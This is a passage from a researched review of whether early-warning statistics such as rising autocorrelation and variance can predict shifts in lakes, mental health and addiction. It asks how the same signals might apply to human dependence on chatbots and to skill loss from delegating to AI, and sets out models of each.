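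The experiments also had untouched lakes for comparison. Most monitoring studies compare a lake only with its own past, so an unusual run of weather can look like a loss of stability. Comparison with an untouched lake is useful only if both lakes experience the same outside disturbances. Even then, one untouched lake cannot establish a false-alarm rate, because it shows only that the method gave no false alarm in a single case.

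Frequent sampling matters because autocorrelation fades as the time between measurements grows. If a population's recovery rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1 per day, autocorrelation in daily data rises from 0.82 to 0.90. In monthly data it rises from 0.002 to 0.05, which would be almost impossible to distinguish from zero. Gsell and colleagues studied plankton that reproduce within days, but their records had one value every two weeks or every month. They found no difference in the signals' success between the two intervals, perhaps because both were too long.

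Gsell told the magazine Resource (2017) that newer equipment that can collect data daily or hourly might make prediction possible. The cost is considerable. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter says the intense, continuous monitoring his method needs may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

More frequent measurements don't help if the record is too short. Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer show in *No warning for slow transitions* that the length required depends on how fast the system responds. A forest that takes decades to recover from a fire needs a far longer record than a pond of algae. Chatbot logs record every session, so they would match the experiments in measurement frequency, but researchers couldn't tell from them what was pushing a particular user or who would make a fair comparison.

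Ecologists have lowered their claims accordingly. Scheffer told Resource that nobody can ever predict a shift, because chance plays a part in it, and that his group now calls the signals "indicators of resilience" instead of early-warning signals. O'Brien and colleagues want the field to move away from critical transitions and measure stability directly, so that a loss of stability would be a concern whether or not a tipping point lay ahead. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, reviewing the field in 2026, still see promise in the signals as evidence of changing resilience, to use alongside other monitoring and knowledge of the ecosystem, but not as forecasts of collapse.

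Their review calls the signals necessary but not sufficient evidence of an approaching transition. "Necessary" seems too strong, because the review also describes cases where recovery speeds up before a transition and both autocorrelation and variance fall. This can happen when slow change narrows the range of states from which a system can recover without weakening the pull back toward the attractor. If either a rise or a fall can come before a shift, an observer has to know how the system works to tell which one is a warning.

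## How well have they predicted depression and other changes in mental health?

Mood is easier to sample than a lake because people can report their own every few hours. In ecological momentary assessment, psychologists ask people short questions about their present state, often several times a day and usually by phone. The theory applies to mood fairly directly. Someone's usual mood is the attractor, a quarrel or a failed exam is a disturbance, and a person approaching a depression should take longer and longer to recover from such events.

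### Comparing different people

Van De Leemput, Wichers and colleagues (2014), in *Critical slowing down as early warning*, proposed that mood may have alternative stable states separated by tipping points. They studied 535 people from the general population and 93 people with depression. In both groups, people whose symptoms were about to change had higher autocorrelation and variance in their momentary moods than people whose symptoms were not. Their emotions were also more strongly correlated with one another.

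That is not yet evidence of slowing down. Suppose a woman's mood has had an autocorrelation of 0.5 since her teens, while her brother's rises from 0.2 to 0.4 over one spring. A week of ratings in May would suggest that she is closer to a tipping point, although only his recovery is getting slower. To detect slowing, researchers have to estimate autocorrelation repeatedly in the same person. Wichers and Groot (2016) acknowledged in *Critical slowing down as a personalized early warning signal for depression* that the 2014 study had not done this.

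Many other comparisons have the same limitation. *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* (Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that typically collected about a week of ratings per person. People with mental health problems generally had higher autocorrelation and variance than people without them. In some studies, higher values also predicted worsening months or even two and a half years later, but in others they did not.

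Schreuder, Hartman and colleagues (2020), in *Early warning signals in psychopathology*, tried to repeat the 2014 result in twins, mostly adolescents, who rated their feelings ten times a day for six days. Among the 180 whose depressive symptoms rose over the following year, autocorrelation in feeling down or listless did not predict the size of the rise. The only link they found to a later change was between autocorrelation in feeling suspicious and an increase in unease and mistrust around other people. Autocorrelation was associated with the symptoms people already had at the start, including depression, and this pattern held in a second dataset. A few days of ratings may therefore mostly reflect symptoms people already have. Schreuder and colleagues suggest that signals of depression might appear only some weeks beforehand, in which case six days of ratings a year in advance could not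 detect them.

### A man who rated his mood for 239 days

Wichers and Groot supplied the first suitable record, from a 57-year-old man with several past episodes of depression. He had taken antidepressants for eight and a half years and was coming off them. He rated his mental state up to ten times a day for 239 days, producing nearly 1,500 sets of answers, and filled in a depression questionnaire every week. His dose of venlafaxine fell from 150 mg to zero between days 42 and 98. Neither he nor the researchers knew the dose schedule, so he could not have adjusted his answers to fit it.

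Around day 127, four weeks after the taper ended, his depression score jumped. He and his psychiatrist later decided to restart the medication.

Wichers and Groot removed the slow trends from his ratings and calculated autocorrelation and variance in a 30-day moving window. Both rose before the jump. Five components of his mental state (positive mood, negative mood, unrest, worry and suspicion) also increasingly predicted one another as the relapse approached. These changes in one person matched the pattern expected from the theory.

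The taper is a rival explanation, though, because withdrawing a drug that steadies mood might make mood more volatile even if no attractor is disappearing. Cabrieto, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2018), in *Testing for the Presence of Correlation Changes in a Multivariate Time Series*, reanalysed the five components with four tests for abrupt changes in correlation. They dated the change to day 76 with one test, day 89 with two and day 116 with the fourth. All of these dates precede the relapse, but days 76 and 89 fall within the taper. The correlations also kept rising after day 127, when they should have fallen if the man had settled into a new stable state. Cabrieto and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

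This patient had no comparison case like Peter Lake's untouched neighbour. Two small studies came closer to having one. Helmich and colleagues summarise a study of six people in remission from depression, one of whom relapsed. The signals appeared in that person but also in one of the four classed as having no shift. *An investigation of the potential clinical utility of critical slowing down* followed four people through daily surveys and found the signals in the one who relapsed, but the signals might not be specific to relapse. Each study had only one relapse, so neither could measure how often the signals work.

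### Larger studies

Measuring how well these signals predict a shift takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real shifts that an alarm preceded, and specificity is the share of cases without a shift in which the detector raised no alarm. Both are needed because a detector that always raises an alarm has perfect sensitivity but is useless, as is one that never raises an alarm, despite its perfect specificity.

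Helmich and colleagues collected both figures from the within-person studies published or circulated by 2024. The four studies below used a moving window and had more than a handful of participants. Most figures are ranges because the researchers tried several settings, and the rows are only roughly comparable because the studies used different methods.

| Group | Ratings | With / without a shift | Autocorrelation: sensitivity | Autocorrelation: specificity | Standard deviation: sensitivity | Standard deviation: specificity |
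|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk young adults | 1 a day, 183 days | 26 / 71 | 24–30% | 70–76% | 30–38% | 60–67% |
| Bipolar disorder | 5 a day, about 4 months | 11 / 9 | 25–36% | 75–84% | 15–38% | 67–72% |
| In remission, tapering medication | 5 a day, about 4 months | 19 / 18 | 37–42% | 78–94% | 26–37% | 89–94% |
| In treatment for depression | 5 a day, about 4 months | 9 / 32 | 44% | 73% | 11% | 88% |

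The young adults had had mental health problems in childhood. Autocorrelation had a specificity of 70 to 76%, so 24 to 30% of the people who did not get worse set off an alarm anyway. The share was the same among those who did get worse. If it was 27% in both groups, about 7 of the 26 people with a shift would set off an alarm, and so would about 19 of the 71 without one. About 27% of the alarms would then be right. Since 27% of all 97 people had a shift, a doctor would learn nothing new from an alarm. Any test whose sensitivity and specificity add up to 100% is no better than chance. The standard deviation did no better in this group, and perhaps slightly worse.

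Among people tapering antidepressants, by contrast, autocorrelation rose in 7 or 8 of the 19 whose depression returned and in 1 to 4 of the 18 who stayed well, depending on the settings. Even the worst pairing of these figures gives 7 correct alarms out of 11, or 64%, in a group where 51% relapsed. The best pairing gives 8 out of 9. The alarms were therefore informative, although most relapses came without one.

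Those figures come from an early version of *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal* (Smit, Helmich and colleagues, 2025). In the final version, signals preceded 32.9% of recurrences, averaged across different analysis methods. People who relapsed had, on average, more than three times as many significant signals across their emotions as people who stayed well. Smit and colleagues call this the first systematic evidence that the signals occur more often before depression returns.

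It is less clear whether the signals were detecting slower recovery. Variance trends differed between the two groups, but autocorrelation trends did not. Larger shocks also raise variance, and people whose lives are becoming harder may well experience them. An accurate warning might still be useful to a clinician, whatever caused the rise in variance. But without a clear difference in autocorrelation, the result supports watching for mood swings more than it supports the theory.

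Bos, Schreuder and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder*, followed 20 patients who had each had at least two episodes in the previous year. They counted a shift when a weekly score for mania or depression rose by at least six points. The chance of a given kind of shift was 32 to 36% before considering any signals, 46 to 48% given a rise in autocorrelation, and 29 to 41% given a rise in standard deviation. The absence of a signal did not mean a shift was unlikely.

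Some of the 17 feelings and symptoms they tracked seemed to predict shifts much better. Signals in feeling full of ideas, worried or agitated were right 65 to 100% of the time. But these were the best performers of the 17, and the researchers had only seven patients without a shift in whom to check for false alarms, so a score of 100% could easily be lower in another group.

In the treatment group, these percentages depend on very few people. A sensitivity of 44% means that autocorrelation rose before the shift in 4 of 9 people, and one more would have raised it to 56%. Autocorrelation also rose in roughly 9 of the 32 people who had no shift, so it may have helped slightly to predict one. The standard deviation rose before 1 of the 9 shifts and gave false alarms at almost the same rate.

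Time-varying autoregressive models made fewer false alarms than the moving window but missed nearly all of the changes. Their sensitivity was 6 to 10% in the young adults and 6% in the treatment group, with specificities of 95% or more. Slofstra and colleagues (2018) used this approach on 42 people in remission and detected none of the 22 relapses. Participants gave ten ratings a day but on only three days a week, and Helmich and colleagues think the gaps impaired the analysis.

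Two other studies in the review did not show that autocorrelation rises before symptoms do. Curtiss and colleagues (2023) found that it rose more steeply in people whose depression got worse over eight weeks, but could not tell which change came first. Ludwig and colleagues (2024) followed 29 people with bipolar disorder for a year. Autocorrelation rose late in the run-up to mania, when early symptoms were already present, and it rose during depressive episodes rather than before them. A signal that appears with the symptoms may still help with diagnosis, even though it can't warn of them in advance.

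### Better or worse?

The review *A complex systems approach to the study of change in psychotherapy* describes studies of depression treatment in which stronger fluctuations came before both sudden improvements and sudden setbacks. According to the review, there are too few of these studies for firm conclusions. If the pattern holds, a therapist who sees a patient's mood becoming unstable would need to know whether improvement or a setback was more likely before deciding whether to step in.

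Schreuder, Wigman and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down*, tried to predict the direction of symptom change from fluctuations in feelings. In each time window, they found the combination of feelings that varied most, then checked which side of its distribution had the longer tail. If that tail lay toward sadness and anxiety, they predicted that these feelings would increase. They measured the trend in this prediction from window to window.

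The researchers first applied the method to the man who had tapered his medication. From day 89, more than a month before his relapse, it predicted more negative feelings and fewer positive ones. This was a demonstration rather than a forecast, because they already knew he had relapsed.

The harder test used the 122 at-risk young adults, who filled in a diary every evening for six months. The method was right for 34 of them, or 27.9%. When Schreuder and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's days, which removes any real trend, it was still right for 20.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A stricter version of the analysis did better on the real data than on shuffled data (22.9% against 11.8%). But of the 65 people with a clear trend in the main analysis, the trend was in the right direction for 33, about as many as expected by chance.

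The method might work better for large changes, as Schreuder and colleagues suggest. Its accuracy was 41.7% among the tenth of participants whose symptoms changed most, but that is only 5 of 12 people. Among the top quarter, it was 26.7%. Many of the other changes were too small to count as shifts, and the median change was 12 points on a scale that runs to 450.

### Were these fair tests?

Helmich and colleagues conclude that the findings do not support using the signals to predict whether someone's mental health will worsen or improve. Most shifts came without a signal, and about a quarter of the people who did not shift had one.

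Live monitoring would probably do worse. In every study reviewed, the researchers first found out who had shifted and then looked back for a signal. Bos and colleagues, for example, searched the two weeks before each known shift. In live monitoring, the timing of any shift would be unknown, so each person would have to be tested repeatedly. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, someone tested weekly for 20 weeks would have a 64% chance of at least one. Overlapping windows would make the true figure lower, but still well above 5%. Stricter thresholds would reduce false alarms but miss even more shifts.

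Cui and colleagues reply that much of the research did not test the theory properly. The signals should appear only when a steady state is losing stability, shortly before the shift, and in a variable that the loss of stability affects. Cui and colleagues argue that researchers often ignore these conditions. For instance, some measured symptoms only at the beginning and end of a study, so they could not tell when a shift had happened or whether it was abrupt.

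The attempt to predict direction can fairly be criticized because Schreuder and colleagues interviewed the young adults before and after the six months of diaries and, as they acknowledge, could have missed sudden shifts in between. If someone got worse in the fourth month, the last two months of the diary would describe the new state rather than the approach to it.

This explanation is less convincing for the record as a whole. The people tapering antidepressants began in remission, about as close to a healthy resting state as a clinical study is likely to get. They rated their moods five times a day for four months, and the tapering was a plausible reason for their stability to decline. Those conditions may be why the signals did best in this group, but two thirds of recurrences still came without a warning signal.

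The reply also makes the theory hard to refute. As Helmich and colleagues point out, a defender can explain any missing signal by saying that the researchers measured the wrong thing, and any false alarm by saying that they overlooked a real shift. To avoid this problem, researchers would need to establish beforehand, from other evidence, who is likely to have a tipping point, and then test the signals on those people. The results might vindicate Cui and colleagues, but the signals would lose much of their appeal, because psychologists had hoped to use them without first understanding what was driving each patient's illness.

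### Records that nobody has to fill in

Few people will answer five questionnaires a day for months. Six patients invited to Bos and colleagues' study declined because they expected it to be too burdensome. Phones and wristbands can record movement or heart rate without effort from the wearer, much as a chatbot's log records use. But Helmich and colleagues report that studies looking for the signals in such data had similar results to those using mood ratings. Exercise, smoking and medication strongly affect these measurements and can easily hide any slowing.

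Some later work is more encouraging about passive records, though not about slowing down in particular. *Day-to-day variability in activity levels detects transitions to depressive symptoms* (2025) reports that in bipolar disorder, this variability detected shifts toward depression earlier than changes in sleep or mood did. Because greater variability is a change in variance, it has the same ambiguity as the mood swings of people tapering medication.

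*Digital Phenotyping of Behavioral Instability*, a multicentre study from November 2026, instead starts from the premise that in most disorders people get worse gradually, with their routines loosening, their activity fluctuating and their social contacts changing before they reach a crisis. Slowing can also precede some gradual changes, but if a person's behaviour is already visibly changing, comparing it with their own past behaviour may be enough.

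A larger project, WARN-D, could help settle which signals are useful. Its protocol, *Building an Early Warning System for Depression*, describes plans to test critical slowing down alongside many other candidate signals and to use machine learning to search the data for further predictors of depression. The project would thus compare critical slowing down with simpler predictors, which most earlier studies did not do.

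### Relapse into addictive behaviour

Smoking, drinking, gambling and gaming resemble dependence on a chatbot more than depression does, because each involves repeated behaviour that a person may struggle to control. Researchers have hardly tested early-warning signals on them. Foo, Noori and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamical state transitions into addictive behaviour and their early-warning signals*, examined physical activity and drinking behaviour in a study of alcoholism. No published study appears to have measured the sensitivity and specificity of rising autocorrelation or variance as a warning of relapse into any of the four.

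In a pilot trial of a therapy for alcohol use disorder, *DAILY*, participants who relapsed had, on average, more irregular mealtimes and bedtimes than those who stayed abstinent. Like the early work on depression, this compares different people, so it cannot show that anyone's routine became less stable before a relapse. The trial did track day-to-day changes in when people got up, and drift in that time predicted craving on the same day, which is too late to be much of a warning.

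Potter, Haaland and colleagues note in *A time-varying model of the dynamics of smoking lapse* that most smokers who try to quit have their first lapse within a week. Researchers have often asked people who are quitting to report on themselves several times a day, but even five ratings a day would yield only 35 in a week, barely enough for one moving window and far too few to show a trend across several. People who lapse that soon have also had little time to settle into a stable state that could then become unstable.

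The cause of a lapse may matter as much as its timing. Perski (2023) describes research in which a person's risk of a lapse fluctuates with mood and circumstances. According to relapse prevention theory, a high-risk situation triggers the lapse. If a smoker who has been coping well accepts a cigarette at a party, that is a noise-induced shift and may come without warning. A gradual slide into heavy use would give a detector more time, but studies of people who have just quit provide little evidence about whether warning signals would appear during such a slide.

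For compulsive use of digital products, the idea is still theoretical. *Neural Reward Processing in Digital Addiction*, published in May 2026, describes such use using the concepts of attractors and critical slowing down, and suggests that slower recovery from disruptions and a narrowing range of activities might come before harmful habits take hold. It presents these concepts as a way of thinking about digital addiction, and states that nobody has yet shown that the condition has these properties.

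## Why do the signals miss real shifts and appear when none follows?

Small samples explain some of the misses and false alarms in the mental health studies. Many others have identifiable causes, nearly all of which could also arise in a chatbot log.

### Shifts without slowing

A signal can appear before a shift only if recovery slows first, and Helmich and colleagues describe several changes in mental health where it would not. One is an abrupt change in conditions, such as a treatment that suddenly stops. Until then, the person recovers from setbacks as quickly as ever, so the data show no slowing. For a chatbot user, the equivalent might be a new job that involves using an assistant all day, or a new model that is suddenly much more enjoyable to talk to than the old one. Noise-induced shifts, such as one that follows a bereavement, can also come without any earlier slowing, and so without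 warning.

A state can also move gradually without becoming less stable. Suppose someone's nightly chat gets one minute longer every week. After two years it is an hour and three quarters longer, but the person still returns to their usual level after a bad evening as fast as before. The standard procedure would remove the evidence of this change, because it begins by subtracting the slow trend.

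When conditions change fast but not instantly, the signals may come late. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, found that autocorrelation and variance in a simple model rose some time after conditions changed fastest. The tipping also came late, so the signals may still have been useful.

No other statistic works in all the cases where these signals fail. In *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) review rapid shifts that happen without critical slowing down and call for new signals to cover them. They also caution that a pattern that indicates danger in one system can indicate the opposite in another.

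### Slowing that the data do not show

Even when recovery slows, the record may be too short to show it. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues simulated honeybee colonies in which a rising death rate slows recovery, as the theory requires. In a 10,000-day simulation, the signals became statistically significant after about 1,600 days. In a one-year simulation, no lasting signal appeared, even with ten measurements a day. Real colonies infested with mites can collapse within one or two years. A chatbot log might therefore also be too short, even if it is detailed.

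Calmer surroundings can also hide slowing. If the recovery rate halves while the shocks shrink by about 30%, variance does not change. A student who goes home for a long holiday might face fewer deadlines and quarrels, and their log would look reassuring even if they were recovering more slowly from each one. Morr and Boers (2023) call this masking in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, and point out that it also affects autocorrelation if the shocks become shorter-lived.

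The measured variable may also not reflect the direction in which the system is losing stability. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) showed in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* that the usual signals can then fail to appear, even in fairly simple ecological models. They add that researchers often learn which direction matters only after the collapse. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a related problem in a system with two directions. At first, the direction that would eventually tip recovered faster than the other. Their method tracks the slowest recovery, so it showed little trend until shortly before the tipping point.

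Session time could easily be the wrong variable to track for a chatbot user. Someone might be losing the habit of calling friends when upset, and recovering more slowly each time a friend cancels, while their time with the chatbot stays steady.

### Three assumptions

Cui and colleagues accuse researchers of ignoring three conditions: the system must start at a single resting level (a point attractor), researchers must measure the signal shortly before the shift, and the signal must come from the variables in which the system is losing stability.

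The way a study defines a shift can break the first assumption. In their bipolar study, Bos and colleagues counted a large enough weekly rise in symptoms as a shift, even if the score fell straight back. If someone had one terrible week but never left their original state, the lack of a signal beforehand could therefore count as a miss.

The second assumption matters because a shift raises both statistics by itself. Suppose someone uses a chatbot for about 30 minutes a day, give or take 10, and each day's use is unrelated to the last. Then their use jumps to about 90 minutes a day and stays there. Six days later, the autocorrelation over a 30-day window is about 0.7 instead of 0, and the variance is nearly seven times as high, even though recovery never slowed. Cui and colleagues found in simulations that removing the trend does not solve this, because it works poorly on sudden changes. In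 a study, a window that overlaps the shift can make a missed warning look like a successful one. In live monitoring, the same overlap causes a false alarm whenever the jump is harmless, as when a translator takes on a large new client.

On the third assumption, Cui and colleagues found no clinical study that calculated its signals from the same variables it used to detect the shift. When they re-examined the record of the man who came off his antidepressants, his weekly symptom scores seemed to depart clearly from a steady level, but his momentary mood ratings did not, and Wichers and Groot had found the signals in the mood ratings. The rise in autocorrelation may therefore have been unrelated to his relapse. This weakens the best-known success in the field, which was already hard to separate from the effects of the taper. A chatbot study would have the same flaw if it took its signals from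 session times and its outcome from a dependence questionnaire.

### Slowing that leads nowhere

False alarms can happen even when recovery has slowed, because slowing can also precede smooth changes. In the honeybee models, the healthy colony's equilibrium size shrinks to zero as the death rate rises, with no sudden drop to a distant state. An alarm in such a case correctly indicates a loss of stability, but no jump follows. It might still be useful for a user sliding gradually into dependence, although the slide would be visible in the amount of use anyway.

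Pressure can also build and then ease. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a system with a tipping point at a pressure of 2. The pressure peaked at 2.5 in half the runs and at 1.5 in the other half, then fell. Forecasts were much less accurate than in runs where the pressure rose and stayed high, because it is hard to tell from the rise whether the pressure will cross the tipping point. A student in exam weeks may be in this position. They are tired, and their late-night sessions take longer to subside after each setback. A trend line through the record predicts a shift in three weeks, but the exams will be over by then.

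### Signals without slowing

The statistics can also rise when recovery has not changed. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, generated 24 series by adding random noise to ordinary curves of growth and decay. None of the curves could tip, yet standard deviation and autocorrelation both rose in 11 of the series.

Their quadratic growth curve, which climbs from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps with noise of 0.01, shows why. In the first 500-step window the curve is almost flat, so nearly all the variation is noise. In the last window it climbs by almost 0.1, which triples the standard deviation and raises autocorrelation from about 0 to about 0.9. A person whose new job requires a little more AI help every week, and then a lot more, would produce a similar record.

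Removing the trend eliminated all of these false signals, while rescaling the data eliminated none. Jäger and Füllsack then tested global surface temperatures. Both statistics rose in the raw data, but not after the researchers subtracted a moving average. This cause of false alarms is therefore fairly easy to correct, as long as the change is smooth.

Changes in the shocks are harder to deal with. Take a user with a recovery rate of 1 per day and consider three changes:

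| Change | Recovery rate (per day) | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief shocks become twice as large | stays at 1 | stays at 0.37 | 4 times as high |
| Recovery slows, with the same brief shocks | falls to 0.25 | rises from 0.37 to 0.78 | 4 times as high |
| Pressures last about five days instead of one | stays at 1 | rises from 0.74 to 0.93 | 1.7 times as high |

The first two changes have the same effect on variance but differ in their effect on autocorrelation. In the last row both statistics rise, as they would if the user were losing stability, but the pressures are no stronger at any given moment and only last longer. An analyst who read an autocorrelation of 0.93 as a measure of recovery speed would conclude that a disturbance takes almost ten days to fade by half, when it really takes less than one. Exam weeks bring larger and longer-lasting shocks, so a student's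 log could show both signals every June while their ability to recover stayed the same. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) likewise notes that both statistics can rise in purely linear systems, which have no second state to tip into, if the shocks are correlated over time and their character changes.

The figures in the last row come from formulas that Morr and Boers derived for lasting shocks. The recovery rate and the rate at which the shocks fade are interchangeable in these formulas, so slow recovery from brief shocks gives the same autocorrelation as quick recovery from long ones. Autocorrelation alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

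Morr and Boers propose using the correlations between measurements one, two and three steps apart to estimate both how fast a system recovers and how fast the shocks to it fade. This gives two rates but does not show which is which, so they assume that shocks fade faster than the system recovers. That assumption is often reasonable for the climate but doubtful for people, who may get over a bad evening in a day while the divorce behind it lasts a year.

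In *Illusions of Criticality*, Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024) describe a broader version of the problem in stable systems whose parts influence one another unequally. For example, if worry strongly increases someone's chatbot use but the use hardly affects the worry, a small worry can cause a large, temporary climb in use before both fade. The researchers show that such systems can produce rising variance and autocorrelation far from any tipping point, and more persistently if the imbalance grows over time. The lasting pressures in the table are an extreme case, where influence runs in only one direction.

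They also found evidence of this behaviour in brain recordings from epileptic seizures. Their claim that the mechanism is nearly universal needs qualifying, because the effect requires a strong imbalance. Almost every system has some imbalance of this kind, but we can't tell from the mathematics how often human habits have a strong one.

### Records that ended in collapse

In 1968 the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction that rested partly on a mathematics instructor's testimony. He calculated that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. The second chance can be much higher, because several innocent people may match in a large population.

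In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue that researchers risk a similar mistake when they test the signals on historical collapses. They simulated a population that would die out if it fell below a threshold, and kept conditions constant so that no tipping point was approaching. In 266 runs, the population collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to have risen before those collapses than in the simulations as a whole.

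A stable population can reach the threshold only through a series of unlucky chance events. While these are happening, successive measurements are similar to each other and far from the usual level, which raises autocorrelation and variance even though the population's tendency to return to that level is as strong as ever. The later collapse doesn't show that the warning was right, because the population was still likely to recover when the warning appeared. Studying only the populations that collapsed leaves out similar ones that recovered.

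A chatbot company could easily repeat this error by examining the logs of users who had become dependent, finding rising autocorrelation in most of them, and calling it a warning sign. It would need to run the same analysis on users who had not become dependent to see whether the rise was less common among them.

Proverbio and colleagues could make such a comparison using data from ten beehives in northern Italy. Five were infested with mites and collapsed, while five received treatment and survived. Variance and autocorrelation in the temperature inside the hive often rose before a collapse, as the theory predicts, so someone who studied only the lost colonies might have found the signals convincing.

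The surviving hives had similar trends. If the signals worked, a randomly chosen collapsing hive would usually have a stronger upward trend than a randomly chosen survivor. In daily temperatures, this was true of 32% of pairs for variance and 48% for autocorrelation. In readings taken every 20 minutes, the figures were 53% and 38%. Guessing would give 50%. Ten hives are too few to trust the exact figures, but they are enough to show that looking only at the five collapses would have been misleading. The season probably contributed to the similar trends, since temperatures in most hives changed pattern around mid-October whether or not the colony was dying.

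### Windows and settings

Moving windows make the evidence look more plentiful than it is. A 150-day log analysed with a 75-day window gives 76 values of autocorrelation, but only the first and last windows have no days in common. If the 76 values were independent, a Kendall's tau of just over 0.15 would count as a significant trend. Because the windows overlap so heavily, much larger values of tau easily arise by chance.

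The result also depends on choices that the theory does not settle. *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ* (Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu, 2022) shows that window size, sampling rate and record length all affect tau, so the same cut-off can be strict for one user and lenient for another. *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* used measurements taken every three days, and lengthening the window from 15 to 30 days often produced downward trends where the researchers expected upward ones.

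Trying several settings and reporting the best makes this worse. With three measures of use, four window lengths, three degrees of smoothing and two indicators, an analyst has 72 results to choose from. If each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the analyst will get three or four significant results on average for a user whose recovery has not slowed. Ashwin and colleagues warn that researchers who choose variables, filters and thresholds this way can find accurate signals of past tipping points and then fail to predict future ones.

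### What the safeguards leave unsolved

The simplest safeguard is to require autocorrelation and variance to rise together. This would rule out the user whose shocks merely doubled in size, but not longer-lasting pressures or a sudden harmless jump in use, which raise both statistics. It also causes real shifts to be missed. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that variability rose before every known crash it examined, without critical slowing down. Requiring both signals would have discarded those warnings, though it would also have avoided seven false alarms from variability alone.

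Comparing the real series with artificial ones, as Dakos and colleagues do, helps protect against false trends caused by overlapping windows, because the analyst processes both in the same way. But the shocks in the artificial series stay the same size throughout, so if exam season changes the size of the real shocks, the resulting trend can still pass as significant.

*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* recommends simulating one version of a system that tips and one that doesn't, then checking how many shifts a detector would catch at each false-alarm rate. Researchers could use this method to learn, before collecting any data, that a planned record was too short. They would first need a believable model of how a chatbot user tips.

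Comparing a user with others helps identify changes caused by events that affect everyone. If autocorrelation rises for all students in June, or for all users in the week of a new model's release, a rise in one user is weak evidence that this user is about to shift. People differ greatly in how they use a chatbot, so each should first be compared with their own past. In simulations, Bandara, Yu and Masuda (*Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, 2026) found that measuring each part of a network against its own baseline made variance-based signals much more consistent. Their baselines came from conditions known to be far from the tipping point, whereas a user's first months on record may already be part of the drift. Comparison with other users also can't account for a private event such as a divorce. And if a new model pushes many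 people toward dependence at once, subtracting what they have in common would remove the change the detector is meant to find.

Fixing the variables, windows and thresholds in advance prevents analysts from picking the most flattering of 72 results, but the chosen settings can still be wrong. A 30-day window may suit someone who recovers in a day but be far too short for someone who takes two weeks. A threshold set on last year's logs may no longer work after the company changes the product.

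## Is there a theoretical case that dependence on AI has a tipping point?

Early-warning signals make most sense for AI users if dependence has a tipping point. Nobody has observed one, but several researchers have built mathematical models that have one. Each model includes a feedback loop, in which a change leads to more change in the same direction. In a lake, for example, murky water kills the plants that keep it clear, so the water gets murkier. Three models from 2026 cover emotional dependence, skill loss and overreliance.

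### AI in place of friends

In *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance*, Wang describes people who turn to AI for advice and reassurance. As they do, their human relationships weaken, which makes AI more attractive and harder to stop depending on.

The model divides a population into casual users (a share e), dependent users (a share a) and people who rely mainly on other people (a share h). A fourth variable, relational capital R, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how available, trusted and satisfying human support is. With the numbers from Wang's worked example, the equations are:

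de/dt = Λ(e + a)h − 0.48e

da/dt = 0.33e − Γa

dR/dt = h(1 − R) − (a + 0.5e)R

Λ, the rate at which existing users draw in others, equals 0.247 + 0.6(1 − R). Γ, the rate at which dependent users recover, equals 0.05 + 0.45R. If R falls from 1 to 0, Λ more than triples and Γ falls to a tenth of its value.

Wang borrows the invasion threshold from the study of epidemics, which depends on how many new users one casual user brings in while everyone's relationships are intact. In the example, a person stays a casual user for 2.07 units of time on average. About 69% of casual users then become dependent, which lasts another 2 units. A person therefore uses AI for an average of 2.07 + 0.69 × 2, or 3.45 units, and brings in 0.85 new users at a recruitment rate of 0.247. Because this is below one, a small group of users dies out.

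A large group of dependent users may persist where a small one would die out, because it erodes relational capital (R). If R fell to zero, each user would bring in about 13 others. The model therefore has a second stable state, in which 48% of people are dependent, 26% are casual users, and R is 0.29. This "trap" exists whenever the invasion number is above about 0.69, well below the threshold of 1 at which even a small group would spread.

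When the invasion number is between 0.69 and 1, a shock such as the sudden release of a very flattering chatbot could push a population into the trap. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* calls this kind of change shock-induced tipping. Slowing would be a poor guide to this danger, because the rate at which a small group of users dies out falls steadily as the invasion number rises, with no distinct change at 0.69, where the trap first appears. The rate is 0.11 at that point, 0.05 at an invasion number of 0.85, and zero at 1.

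The model's healthy state is also odd because it contains no AI use at all. Any lasting group of casual users comes with at least two dependent users for every three casual ones, because casual users keep becoming dependent and recovery takes time. This fits poorly with questionnaires on which most users score near the bottom. Wang chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not fit them to data, so a lower rate of becoming dependent might give a more believable population. As it stands, the model does not allow for a population that uses AI regularly without trouble, the starting point a warning system would need.

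### Skills that fade with delegation

In the model by Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, people delegate tasks to AI when it is better at them than they are. They then practise less, their skill declines, and delegating becomes more attractive still. The two equations are:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is a person's skill and D is the share of tasks they delegate, both from 0 to 1. K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. In the first equation, people learn at rate α on the tasks they still do and forget at rate β on the ones they delegate. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin to relearn. In the second equation, delegation grows at a rate set by γ if the AI is more capable than the person, and at a rate set by δ if other people delegate a lot (D̄ is the average delegation).

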